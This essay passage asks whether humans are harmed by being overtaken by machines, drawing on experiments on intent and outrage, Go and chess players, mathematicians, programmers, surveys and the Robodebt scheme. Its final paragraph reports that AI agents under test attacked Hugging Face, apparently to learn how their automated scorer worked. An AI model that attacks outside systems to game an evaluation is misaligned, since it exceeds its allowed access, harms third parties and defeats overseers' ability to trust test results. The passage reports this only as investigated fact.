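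Nobody in Gray and Wegner's experiment wished the participants any harm, since the partner was following instructions. If the intended shocks hurt more, it was because of what participants believed. A woman might therefore feel extra pain if she wrongly thinks that a machine hates her, but not if she never learns that someone injured her on purpose. This makes it hard to change the intention behind an injury without changing the injury itself, because knowing about the intention may increase the victim's pain. The problem doesn't arise if she dies without knowing what killed her.

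### Judging the damage

People also judge harm to others as worse when it is intentional than when it is accidental, which Cushman (2015) calls one of the oldest and most reliable findings in moral psychology. This is hardly surprising if "worse" means more wrong, but it would be more surprising if people thought the damage itself was larger.

Ames and Fiske (2013), in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, found that people tend to judge a harm to be greater when they think it was intended. In one of their studies, described in Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, 80 people read a short story about a chief executive who made a bad investment that cost his employees money, either by mistake or on purpose. The loss was the same in both versions, but participants who thought he had meant it judged the harm to be greater.

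The exaggeration looks like an error, although one could defend those participants on the grounds that employees whose boss deliberately cheats them have lost money and also have a boss who may do it again. But Ames and Fiske found the same exaggeration when people estimated damage in money, which has a correct answer, and it persisted when they had an incentive to be accurate. The researchers' analysis suggests that it comes from wanting to blame someone.

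Legal training doesn't seem to remove the tendency. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and people without legal training rated the severity of accidental and intentional harms from 1 to 9. The researchers matched the range of harms in the two sets, but every group rated the intentional ones as more severe. The gap was wider among the judges and attorneys, who rated intentional harms about the same as the other participants did but accidental harms lower.

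In *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, participants gave cultural appropriation an average harm rating of 4.49 when the intent was negative, 2.32 when it was positive and 2.99 in a control group. Relative to the control group, bad intentions raised the rating by 1.50 points, while good ones lowered it by only 0.67. Story and colleagues found the reverse for pain, where only kindness made a difference. Perhaps a person receiving shocks takes comfort from a friendly partner, while an onlooker is more interested in finding someone to blame. But the two experiments differ in so many ways that this is only a guess.

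If a county can afford to catch a man who poisons hives or to test the combined effect of legal insecticides, but not both, this bias will favor catching the poisoner, even if the insecticides kill far more bees. Gradual disempowerment would be at a similar disadvantage, because even people who could see it happening might underestimate damage that nobody intended.

### Less outrage at an algorithm

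In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested whether people react less strongly when a machine does harm than when a person does. They based their scenario on a program that Amazon developed to screen job applications and scrapped because it penalized women. Participants read about a fictional software company that hired almost no women because either an algorithm or a human resources specialist had rated them poorly.

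In the main experiment, 770 Americans rated their outrage from 0 to 100, averaging 61 for the algorithm's discrimination and 73 for the specialist's. The researchers call this difference an algorithmic outrage deficit. Their first 240 participants had not shown a statistically significant difference, so they registered a plan for a larger sample and recruited more. They found the deficit in five further studies, though in one, with 1,503 British participants, it was only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

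The proposed explanation is that outrage depends on motive. A man who turns down a female applicant because he dislikes women shows contempt for her, but people are less inclined to see dislike when software turns her down because it learned from old hiring records. Participants did see less prejudice in the algorithm than in the specialist, and statistically this accounted for the whole difference in outrage.

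To test the explanation more directly, Bigman and colleagues told some participants who had made the algorithm. One version named a company run by men and known for treating women badly, and another named a company run by women that paid everyone equally. These are the average ratings from 783 participants on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
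| Human specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from a sexist company | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm, maker not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from an egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

When participants knew that the algorithm's makers were sexist, the algorithm provoked as much outrage as the specialist. This supports the explanation, although participants may simply have been angry about how the company treated its staff.

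Another experiment fits less well. The researchers described the same algorithm either as a calculating tool or as humanlike, with its own tastes and opinions. Participants saw more prejudice in the humanlike version (60 out of 100, compared with 46 for the tool) but were no more outraged by it. Something else about the description must have reduced their outrage by about as much as the perceived prejudice raised it.

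By contrast, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, reported four studies with 1,252 participants in which people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain the conflicting results. Researchers haven't settled when people see less prejudice in software, and the outrage deficit may not appear everywhere.

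### Redress when nobody is blamed

Outrage leads people to punish companies, boycott them and organize against them. If an algorithm provokes less outrage, a woman it rejects may find fewer people willing to take up her case. Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less likely to hold the company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated. Yet an algorithm could do more damage, because it might turn away thousands of women where one manager would turn away hundreds.

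Companies also got less praise when an algorithm, rather than a person, had improved gender equality. Concern for their reputation therefore gives companies less incentive to avoid biased algorithms or to adopt ones that improve equality.

But people can be less angry about a wrong and still want it put right. In a study of 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies, participants were less outraged when the wrong came from an algorithm than when it came from a person (6.16 versus 6.60 out of 7), and the gap was wider among those who said they knew more about AI. Yet how strongly they thought the company should apologize, investigate itself and try to hire more women did not differ significantly between the two cases.

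The company using the software may still face anger. Before participants heard of any discrimination, they were more outraged at the company that used an algorithm than at the one that didn't (24 out of 100, compared with 11). After they heard about it, the figures were 65 and 60, too close for the researchers to tell apart. Outrage at the company with the algorithm rose less, but only because it started higher.

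A law could require employers to compensate rejected applicants whatever the software's makers intended, so no one would need to find a culprit. But passing such a law usually takes public pressure. Campaigners could try to increase that pressure by showing who made the software, but this works best when the makers are unpleasant. In the experiment, outrage was lowest when the makers were egalitarian, although the women had lost the same jobs. Harm without a culprit may be an extreme case of this problem, because an investigation might find only decent people doing their work.

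Most of these participants read about somebody else's rejection, and the applicant herself could react differently. In the replacement studies, people minded robots taking other people's jobs more than robots taking their own.

### Left out of the game

Software that rejects an application has at least processed it. Bratton was describing going entirely unseen, which he thought would be worse than having an enemy. The shock experiments bear on this a little. In Gray and Wegner's unintentional group, the partner didn't know that the participant was getting shocks, and those shocks hurt less than the ones a partner had chosen. So at least for physical pain, an enemy seems worse than someone unaware of doing any damage. The comparison is limited, however, because the partner was trying to be kind, and a machine that didn't register people couldn't try to be kind to them.

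Being ignored can be painful even without physical injury. In a 2004 paper, the psychologists Lisa Zadro, Kipling Williams and Rick Richardson used Cyberball, a computer game in which a participant and two other players throw a ball to one another. In the exclusion version, the others soon stop throwing to the participant. People left out in this way reported lower self-esteem and a weaker sense of belonging, control and meaningful existence.

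Participants felt about as bad when they knew a computer controlled the other players as when they thought the players were people. In a second experiment, it made no difference whether participants believed the other players could choose where to throw or were following a script. The researchers concluded that people react automatically to the slightest sign of exclusion, before they consider who is excluding them or why.

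So a machine can make people feel left out without having any attitude toward them. But the experiment compared people who were ignored with people who were included, and none of the players was an enemy. To test Bratton's claim, researchers would have to compare being ignored with being attacked.

Jane O'Reilly and three colleagues made roughly that comparison in a 2015 paper on ostracism and harassment at work. The employees they surveyed considered ostracism more socially acceptable and less harmful than harassment. But ostracism was more strongly associated with a poor sense of belonging and low wellbeing. In one organization, ostracism also predicted which employees would have left three years later, while harassment did not.

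These results fit the idea that people underestimate how much being ignored hurts. They are weak evidence that being ignored causes more harm than harassment does, because nobody randomly assigned employees to be shunned or insulted. An unhappy employee may avoid his colleagues, who then stop inviting him to lunch, or may notice slights that a happier one would miss. Someone already planning to leave may withdraw from the group. Ostracism was also more common than harassment, which can make its correlation with wellbeing easier to detect. The surveys also could not compare snubs with insults of equal severity.

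Colleagues can also ostracize someone out of malice, which requires noticing him. The survey results therefore can't separate the pain of going unnoticed from the pain of being deliberately snubbed.

Cyberball is closer to being overlooked by a machine, but its participants have been invited to play a game, and they expect the ball because the others threw it to them at the start. People have no similar reason to expect a place in the plans of a machine that makes paperclips. They might still feel excluded if machines had once consulted them and then stopped, but that would be more like losing the deciding role than never having been noticed. People whom machines ignored would also still have friends and families, whereas a Cyberball player has nobody else to play with for those few minutes.

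Cyberball also measures only how people feel, and they feel left out because they can see the other two players throwing the ball to each other. If a machine never registered that people existed, they might not find out until it took something they needed.

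## What happened in fields where machines overtook people

An experiment might have participants think about a superior machine for four minutes, but chess players have lived with one since 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Machines have since passed the best Go players, and by 2026 they were doing a good deal of the work of mathematicians and programmers. Although nobody designed these cases as tests, in some of them people stopped being the best but kept their income and their control over what they did, which is roughly what the all-else-equal test requires.

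### Chess

After Kasparov's defeat, people kept playing chess against one another. Tournament rules forbid help from computers, so the players still choose every move. Spectators still follow the human world championship, although an ordinary phone can run a program that would beat both finalists. Humans are no longer the best at chess, but they have kept their role in it, and the top players still make a living from the game.

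Professional chess players kept their income after machines overtook them because organizers sell a contest between two people, which a machine can't supply. A company that pays for a translation wants the text and may not care who wrote it, so a good enough machine can replace the translator. Chess is therefore a good test of whether losing rank hurts by itself, but a poor guide to what will happen to translators.

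The game's survival suggests that most players either didn't much mind coming second to a machine or got used to it. But the players who cared most about being unbeatable may have quit playing, so the game's survival doesn't show that nobody lost anything.

### Lee Sedol and the Go players who stayed

Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, stopped playing professionally. In March 2016 he lost four games out of five to AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind. He had predicted that he would win, according to *Is AI Making Mastery Obsolete?*. His one win was AlphaGo's only loss in competition, but CNN (2019) reports that he later attributed it to a bug in the program.

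Lee Sedol submitted his retirement letter in November 2019, at 36. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019) counts 18 international and 32 domestic victories in his 24-year career. Lee told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one through "frantic efforts", there would be "an entity that cannot be defeated."

Lee's case is about as close as a real case comes to a loss of rank alone. He did not say that he had lost his income or that anyone had stopped him from playing. Human tournaments continued, and he could have entered them.

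His words also imply that he wasn't number one among humans at the time, so human rivals also stood between him and the top. But he could hope to beat them later, or wait for them to decline with age. If his aim was to be the best Go player there was, AlphaGo had put it permanently out of reach. A desire theorist can count that as a serious loss, since the aim had shaped most of his life.

In a 2024 New York Times interview, summarized in Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* (2024), Lee gave a further reason, that he had no longer been able to enjoy the game. He also said that people used to feel awe at creativity and originality, and that much of this awe had vanished since AI appeared. Enjoyment is a feeling, and awe is other people's admiration. Because the test holds feelings fixed, we would have to imagine that Lee still enjoyed Go and then ask whether he was worse off. His account shows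 that a loss of rank can spoil something a person loves, but it leaves open whether the loss would be bad for a player who still loved the game.

The players who stayed became more original, at least by one measure. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each move, they used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to simulate 10,000 ways the game might continue. They compared the player's chance of winning after the actual move with the chance after the program's best move, and counted a smaller gap as a better decision.

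The quality of Go players' decisions had barely improved in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017. After 2016, players also tended to make their first new move, one that produced a sequence not found in the researchers' records, earlier in the game than the previous trend would suggest.

The new moves improved most. The researchers' estimates can be added up to give the average quality of each kind of move, measured against familiar moves before superhuman AI:

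| Kind of move | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 | +0.60 |
| New | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before AlphaGo, professional Go players usually did worse when they tried something new. Afterwards, the penalty for novelty fell from 0.61 points to about 0.09.

Memorizing the machine's moves may explain part of the players' improvement, but probably not all of it. Shin and colleagues found that players improved even in the moves that differed from the program's first choice, which were about 60% of the total. Moves after the twentieth also improved, although by then 99% of games had reached a sequence with no precedent, so nobody could have learned the right answer in advance. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line.

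The comparison is between two periods, and Shin and colleagues say only that AI "may have" prompted the change. They also used a program to rate the quality of human moves, which favors players who have come to play more like programs, though no better measure is available.

These findings are compatible with Lee's claim that people had lost their awe at originality, because people can lose it even while players produce more original moves than ever. A spectator in 2010 who saw a brilliant new move could believe that nobody else in the world would have found it. Today she can check her phone and see that the program found it in a second. Shin and colleagues measured how well people played, not whether they were happy. But the findings are evidence against the idea that being overtaken makes people give up or merely copy. Shin and colleagues also quote an earlier remark in which Lee himself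 reacted to AlphaGo by deciding that he "must study Go more."

### Mathematicians

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company said that the model had solved at least 372 long-standing problems within weeks. Each solution took, on average, about as much computing power as one of OpenAI's public models uses in three hours of reasoning. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that one result came close enough to the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven claim about prime numbers, that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said it would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", an award often compared to a Nobel prize.

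OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it claims to have solved roughly 9% of them. It hasn't said which ones the model failed to solve. Only 127 of the solved problems came with code that lets a computer check the logic. (Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* gives 300 checked results, perhaps because it counts results instead of problems.) Mathematicians who looked at the papers found some explanations that made no sense and some results that other people had already proved. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts, according to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

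So it would be too strong to say that machines now do all of mathematics better than people. But anyone who starts work on a hard open problem has reason to wonder whether a machine will solve it first.

Kirwin Hampshire wrote about that prospect in *The Dark Night of Mathematics* in July, after a smaller set of results. Archer, writing in UnHerd, describes him as a doctoral student at the University of Victoria. Hampshire considers a consolation he has heard from other mathematicians, that people will still be able to learn, teach and appreciate mathematics, and prove theorems for fun. He objects that nobody will pay them to do it. Then he calls this whole line of thought, including the worry about pay, "evasive". He can't bear to lose discovery, which he says has given people access to something sacred for thousands of years.

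Hampshire asks readers to imagine that a machine has already proved any theorem they might attempt in a hundred wonderful ways, or could do so instantly if someone typed a request. The second case is more interesting, because a mathematician who proved the theorem by hand would be the first to do so. Hampshire still seems to think that the machine's mere ability to prove it would spoil the discovery.

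A man who digs a well by hand next to a working tap may struggle to see the point, even if he never turns on the tap and his well gives real water. If mathematicians come to feel this way, a machine's superior ability will have harmed them even if the machine does no mathematics. That would be a more direct harm from losing rank than most of the others people describe. But the tap removed the need for a well, and being needed is part of a person's role, not their rank. A climber has less to lose in this way because she never thought anybody needed her on the summit.

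Jake Boggan is a useful comparison because he worked on mathematics without being paid for it. He had spent thousands of hours over 24 years on Barnette's conjecture, a problem about networks, while working in other fields. Then he saw a proof of it on OpenAI's list. Nobody had stopped him from thinking about the problem, but he wrote that the news made him "sad in a far-off way" and compared it to hearing that a former girlfriend had died. He is quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who collects such reactions on his blog.

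So his sadness can't have been about income. But he might have felt much the same if a young woman in Budapest had published the proof, because he would still have lost a problem he had enjoyed for a third of a lifetime. A human rival would have left the other problems open, though, and Hampshire fears that a machine will solve them all.

For professionals, the loss of standing is harder to separate from the loss of income. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes an unwritten rule that the best jobs go to the people who proved the hardest theorems. If so, a machine that proves harder ones threatens both a mathematician's standing and her job prospects. According to Tom's Hardware, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster told Business Insider that the October release had wiped out the entire research programs of some people early in their careers. Someone in that position would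 probably struggle to say how much of her distress comes from being overtaken and how much from worry about money.

Senior mathematicians have less to fear about their jobs, so listening to them is one way to reduce the problem. After OpenAI announced in September that its model had solved another celebrated problem, 28 winners of the Fields Medal published an open letter of protest, which more than 8,000 colleagues signed. Few of the medalists can be worried about finding work. They objected that AI companies were using open problems as benchmarks, which could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or deeper understanding. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) quotes a similar complaint from Jordana Cepelewicz, mathematics editor at Quanta Magazine, who said that people pose problems because they make "interesting journeys" and that AI models "just skip to the end".

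Income doesn't explain all of the alarm among mathematicians. Some of their complaints are about what will happen to mathematics, and would apply equally to a secretive human genius who published answers without explanations. Mathematicians are also losing some control over how they work, including those whose salaries are safe. The Week reports that some no longer end their papers with open conjectures, in case AI companies collect them, and that others publish too early for fear that a machine will beat them to it.

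One researcher who replied to Hampshire's essay pointed out that chess had survived computers, but he admitted that senior mathematicians like him are in a "much more comfortable" position. The comparison with chess gives some reason to hope that people will still want to do mathematics. There is less reason to hope they will be paid for it, because universities mostly pay for results and few people would pay to watch someone prove a theorem.

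Other mathematicians are calmer. Harris says in *Knowledge Collapse* that the vast majority go about their routine and like it. In The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame predicts that the job will shift toward choosing directions and judging which ideas are deep. That might keep mathematicians employed, though it wouldn't suit everyone. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) describes its author's favorite activity for a very long time as staring at a blank sheet of paper and thinking. He believes that nobody would stay in the profession without finding the process satisfying. Such people can take from Klowden and Tao's Copernican view that human thought is still worth caring about, but they may have fewer paid hours for it.

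### Programmers and "Deep Blue"

Programmers have named their distress about AI "Deep Blue", which is also the name of the chess computer that beat Kasparov. Willison defines the term as a "sense of psychological ennui leading into existential dread" that many programmers feel as AI moves into their work. He gives most of the credit for it to Adam Leventhal and says it came out of a podcast early in 2026.

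Willison quotes Paul Ford, who used to run a software company. In November 2025, Ford noticed that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had suddenly become much better. It could work for an hour and produce whole websites and apps that were perhaps flawed but credible. With a $200-a-month subscription, he used such a tool to clean up a large data set for a friend, a job he would once have charged $350,000 for.

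Ford enjoyed his weekend, but the manager, designer and two engineers whom his old price would have paid for four to six months might have felt differently about it.

Another programmer, Jeremy Scheff, wrote what he called an obituary for programming. He said that people used to pay him and his colleagues to solve tricky little puzzles, and paid more for trickier ones, because "regular people just couldn't do it!" In his account, that was also why clients let programmers decide how to solve each problem and how long it would take. When machines can solve the puzzles too, programmers lose rank, income and control at the same time, so Scheff's sadness doesn't show how much he valued each.

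A remark by Les Orchard suggests a way to separate fear for income from other causes of distress. He says there were always two kinds of programmer, those who loved the craft and those who just wanted the thing to work. They did the same job side by side, so nobody noticed the difference until AI made them choose between writing code and directing a machine. Both kinds face the same job market, so if fear for income were the only cause, they should be about equally unhappy. But the craft-lovers seem to be the ones grieving, while Willison, commenting on Scheff's obituary, calls language models "the gift that keeps on giving" for the others.

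If that is right, many programmers are mourning an activity. Conffab's *Deep Blue* cites Annie Vella's argument that engineers had built their identities on writing code, which would help explain why losing it hurts. But nobody seems to have measured the difference between Orchard's two groups. The craft-lovers might also have more reason to worry about their jobs, because employers now want people who are happy to direct machines.

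Chad Whitacre's case is clearer about income, because he chose to leave his job and so wasn't mainly afraid of losing it. He spent three twelve-hour days with Claude Code and felt intoxicated. After a long weekend away from it, he said it was as if he'd had another "person" in his head. He later announced that he was leaving the technology industry, with AI as the last straw. He disliked what using the machine did to him, but he didn't complain that it was better than he was.

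Most of the programmers in these accounts are not in despair. Clive Thompson interviewed more than 70 for the New York Times Magazine, and Willison, who was one of them, describes their general attitude as optimistic. Willison says he went through an existential crisis himself some years ago and got over it once he realized how much of a software engineer's work remained. One engineer at Apple told Thompson that having a computer write the code takes the fun out of the work, but he wouldn't give his name for fear of getting into trouble. Other unhappy employees may have kept quiet altogether, but contented people rarely write about mourning their profession, so a collection of blog posts could make the distress look rarer or more common than it is.

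### Douglas Hofstadter's dread

Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, has described being eclipsed more starkly than any of these people. He was once confident that humans were ahead. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, he praised what such systems could do, using GPT-3 as his example, but explained why he thought they were not conscious.

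By 2023 Douglas Hofstadter had changed his mind about where AI was going. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* reports that he told an interviewer it felt as if the human race would soon be "eclipsed and left in the dust". Asked what he meant by "soon", he said that part of him thought five years, part thought twenty, and part had no idea. He said he thought about it practically all the time and that it depressed him more than anything had for a very long time, according to a transcript in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*. One chapter of the recorded interview is titled "I feel diminished, inferior", according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Gödel, Escher, Bach author Doug Hofstadter on why today's AI terrifies him*.

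Hofstadter's testimony is good evidence of a limited kind, like a medical case report of one patient's unusual reaction to a drug. Such a report shows that the reaction can happen, but not how often, and it may not even show that the drug caused it. Hofstadter's testimony shows that a person can be deeply distressed by the prospect of human beings losing first place without worrying about his salary, which Hofstadter, then in his late seventies, never mentioned in these passages.

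He also separates two fears that people usually treat as one. He says that AI might destroy us, but that even if it doesn't, it makes humanity "a very small phenomenon" beside something as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. So he expects to mind even if everyone survives, which is nearly the answer needed by someone who argues that losing our rank is a harm in itself.

It falls short because Hofstadter holds only survival fixed. A society that stood to machines as cockroaches stand to us would presumably also have lost the power to decide. Hofstadter was also losing his theory that machines would take hundreds of years to rival people, and he said that his belief systems were collapsing. A geologist who learned at seventy-eight that her life's work rested on a mistake might be just as miserable, even though nothing had overtaken humanity.

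People know what they feel much better than they know why they feel it. In 2014, Hofstadter told a group of researchers at Google that he was terrified by a program that composed music in the style of famous composers. Machines had not overtaken people at much by then, so his dread began with the idea. Dreading something before it happens can be reasonable, but someone who does so can't yet report what living with it is like. Chess players can, because machines have overtaken them, and most kept playing.

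### What surveys ask

Surveys can measure how common such feelings are, but most don't include questions about them. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) describes a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, who were asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. About 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Over the next 20 years, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. These answers don't show why people were concerned, and there could be many reasons.

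Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February. Its published questions cover topics such as privacy, regulation and chatbots, but none concerns purpose or human uniqueness. About 40% of respondents expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected a negative effect on themselves.

Early in 2025, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked hundreds of technology experts how AI would change various human capacities by 2035. *Experts' views on being human in 2035* reports that most expected mostly negative change in nine of them, including "sense of identity and purpose". The center put the same questions to 1,005 American adults that July. Elon University's *Poll* reports that 42% expected a more negative effect on "self-identity, meaning and purpose in life", and 9% a more positive one. For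 individual agency, the figures were 49% and 11%. When the center consulted experts again in 2026, their greatest worry was the loss of human agency (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026). Experts who choose to respond may be unusually anxious, but their emphasis on agency suggests that they care more about whether humans make the decisions than about how humans rank.

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a survey of 1,505 American adults that the center ran in May, includes the most pointed question. Respondents had to choose between two statements about AI. Sixty-four percent chose the statement that by "replacing human beings in most tasks," AI would "undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life." The other 36% chose the statement that by "freeing human beings from most routine tasks," AI would "allow us to find greater purpose and meaning in life."

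This may not be evidence of a loss beyond income, because the wording mentions replacement but not pay. Someone who imagines being replaced will probably also imagine being unemployed, and it is well known that unemployment can take away a person's sense of purpose. The two statements also describe different events, since "most tasks" covers much more than "most routine tasks". People who expected no change had no option to choose.

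The same survey has a more revealing result, from the 1,163 participants who used large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Of these users, 56% thought that the models were smarter than they were, up from 49% early in 2025. They also said how often they felt certain things about AI:

| Feeling | Always or very often |
|---|---|
| Curious | 45% |
| Smart | 32% |
| Optimistic | 28% |
| Empowered | 23% |
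| Anxious | 13% |
| Threatened | 9% |
| Obsolete | 7% |
| Useless | 5% |

At least seven in eight of the people who thought AI was smarter didn't often feel obsolete, even if everyone who often felt obsolete was in that group. More users said that AI had improved their self-confidence (37%) than said it had worsened it (7%). Few of those who already believe that a machine outranks them seem to suffer much for it. This agrees with the laboratory evidence, in which superior ability alone had little effect.

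A survey of chatbot users may miss people who feel humiliated by chatbots, because they may avoid using them. Being less clever than a machine is also different from belonging to a species that is less clever than machines, because a user who feels outclassed may still trust that a human expert somewhere is ahead.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center's next survey, *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), came closer to separating the loss of pay from the loss of meaning. In it, 83% of American adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, and 68% expected most jobs to pay too little for a decent lifestyle. Separately, 65% agreed that if AI made work less meaningful, people would lose their sense of purpose and dignity. But the survey never asked whether people would still lose their purpose if their pay were safe. Its question about purpose also didn't ask respondents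 to imagine that machines were better than people, only that work had become less meaningful, which might happen because of dull tasks and a bad manager.

In March 2026, Verasight surveyed 1,000 adults about another loss, the feeling that one's purpose is one's own. *Nearly half doubt a sense of purpose found with AI* (2026) reports that 45% disagreed that a sense of purpose they had clarified with AI's help would still feel like their own, while 22% agreed. This worry doesn't depend on machines overtaking people, since a person could have it about advice from a much less capable machine or from a relative.

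None of these questions separates lost centrality from lost jobs. In two others, respondents at least assume that a machine is good at the work or judge for themselves that it is. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports on YouGov's late-2025 survey of 51,993 Americans for Anthropic, in which nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work, even on the tasks where they rated AI most capable. But 64% of those surveyed worried about job losses, and that worry could by itself explain why people would not want a capable machine involved in their work.

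The other question was about medical scans, and respondents answered it as potential patients with no job to protect. In March 2026, pollsters at Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults to suppose that AI could read scans better than people could. According to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026), 81% still wanted a human involved, preferring a combination of human and AI input to AI alone. The pollsters didn't ask why. Some respondents may have thought that two readers would catch more tumors than one, and others may have wanted a person to answer for the decision.

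## Incident records and risk classifications

Most people in those surveys worried about harms that hadn't happened yet, but in Australia, software too simple to have intentions has already caused harm. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a program popularly known as "Robodebt" to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* explains that the program compared the fortnightly income people had reported with the annual income on their tax returns. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the program issued a debt notice without anyone checking.

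### How the false debts arose

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt treated people's annual income as if they had earned it evenly over the year, a method called income averaging.

Suppose a woman earns $1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13. The benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. (The rules are simplified and the amounts invented.) She earns nothing while she is out of work, so she correctly receives the full $500. Averaging spreads her wages over the year:

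average income = (13 × $1,500) / 26 = $750 a fortnight

On that income, her benefit would have been only $175. The program therefore calculates that she received $325 too much in each of 13 fortnights and sends her a demand for $4,225, although she owes nothing.

Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned the same amount every fortnight. But people often claim a benefit for part of a year because their income has changed, so the method was least reliable for the people it was most likely to flag.

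Officials had some warning of this. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), they had used averaging before, but seldom, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the result was right. In 2014 the Department of Human Services, which developed the scheme, found that just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand. That is a very poor result for a method of billing people, even though the figure counts small differences as well as large ones.

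Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, which comes to roughly A$4,000 each. The government that later set up the inquiry puts the number of victims at over 500,000, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

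Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that people took out loans, used credit cards or drained their retirement savings to pay debts they didn't owe. Some told the inquiry that the demands had made them anxious and depressed. BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the inquiry found at least three known suicides resulting from the scheme and was confident there had been others. The deaths may have led officials to review the individual cases, but AAP's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* quotes the inquiry's finding that they did not lead either department involved to review the scheme itself.

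The Federal Court found the Robodebt scheme unlawful in late 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action, reduced to zero every debt based on averaging, and apologized, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024).

### Who was responsible for Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that people made mistakes, people ignored warnings and some people hid them. It did not treat the debts as a computer error.

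The idea came from a branch of the Department of Human Services that was under pressure to find savings. Two of its officials, neither of them a lawyer, misread a section of the law that allows averaging in certain circumstances. The Commission found no evidence that they knew then that their plan was unlawful. But the Department of Social Services advised that the plan would need a change in the law. According to the Attorney-General's Department, Human Services responded by simply removing the references to averaging from its briefing.

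The proposal that reached Cabinet in 2015 stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The Commission concluded that one senior official had deliberately set out to mislead Cabinet and that another had known the proposal was misleading. It could not conclude the same about the two officials from the branch, although they had been involved in the redrafting. In a sealed chapter of its report, it also referred some people for further investigation.

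By early 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. The government kept it going and attacked people who complained about it in the media. The ombudsman, the tribunal that hears welfare appeals and other watchdogs did little to hinder it.

Parts of this do look like harm that nobody decided to cause. No official decided that any particular woman should owe $4,225. Two departments each held part of the relevant information and shared it badly, and Cabinet ministers relied on a description someone else had written. A person who received a notice could have searched for a long time without finding anyone who had made the decision about her.

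A harm has no author only if no single person could have prevented it, and a minister could have ended Robodebt at any time. An official who insisted on keeping the word "averaging" in the proposal might have stopped it before it began. Most of the harm is better attributed to indifference. The government wanted savings, and The Canberra Times quotes Holmes as saying that "little to no regard" was given to the people the scheme would affect. Some of the conduct was arguably worse. The Commission heard that welfare fraud was minuscule, though ministers had for years given the opposite impression, and it found that the scheme made many people feel like criminals. Even so, nothing in these findings suggests that anyone set up the scheme to make people suffer.

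The software had no motive, but automation probably mattered because it removed a human check. A clerk working out each debt by hand might have noticed that the answers were wrong, and a few hundred clerks might have refused to go on. The Commission recommended better ways for front-line staff to report what they saw, which suggests that some of them had seen many of the problems. Kulveit and colleagues share this worry. They argue that institutions treat people better if they need people to run them.

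The recommendations include a clear way to challenge an automated decision, a plain explanation of how the system works, published rules that independent experts can examine, and more face-to-face help from staff. All of them would restore ordinary things, such as money, accuracy and someone to complain to. One recipient told The Canberra Times that she had spent hours on the phone and no one would listen. She lost standing in a sense, but an indifferent clerk could have treated her the same way before computers. Decision-making also passed from officials to a program, but the recipients had never made those decisions themselves.

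### What investigators found about the agents' motive

The question of motive is harder when a system chooses its own steps, as AI agents do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

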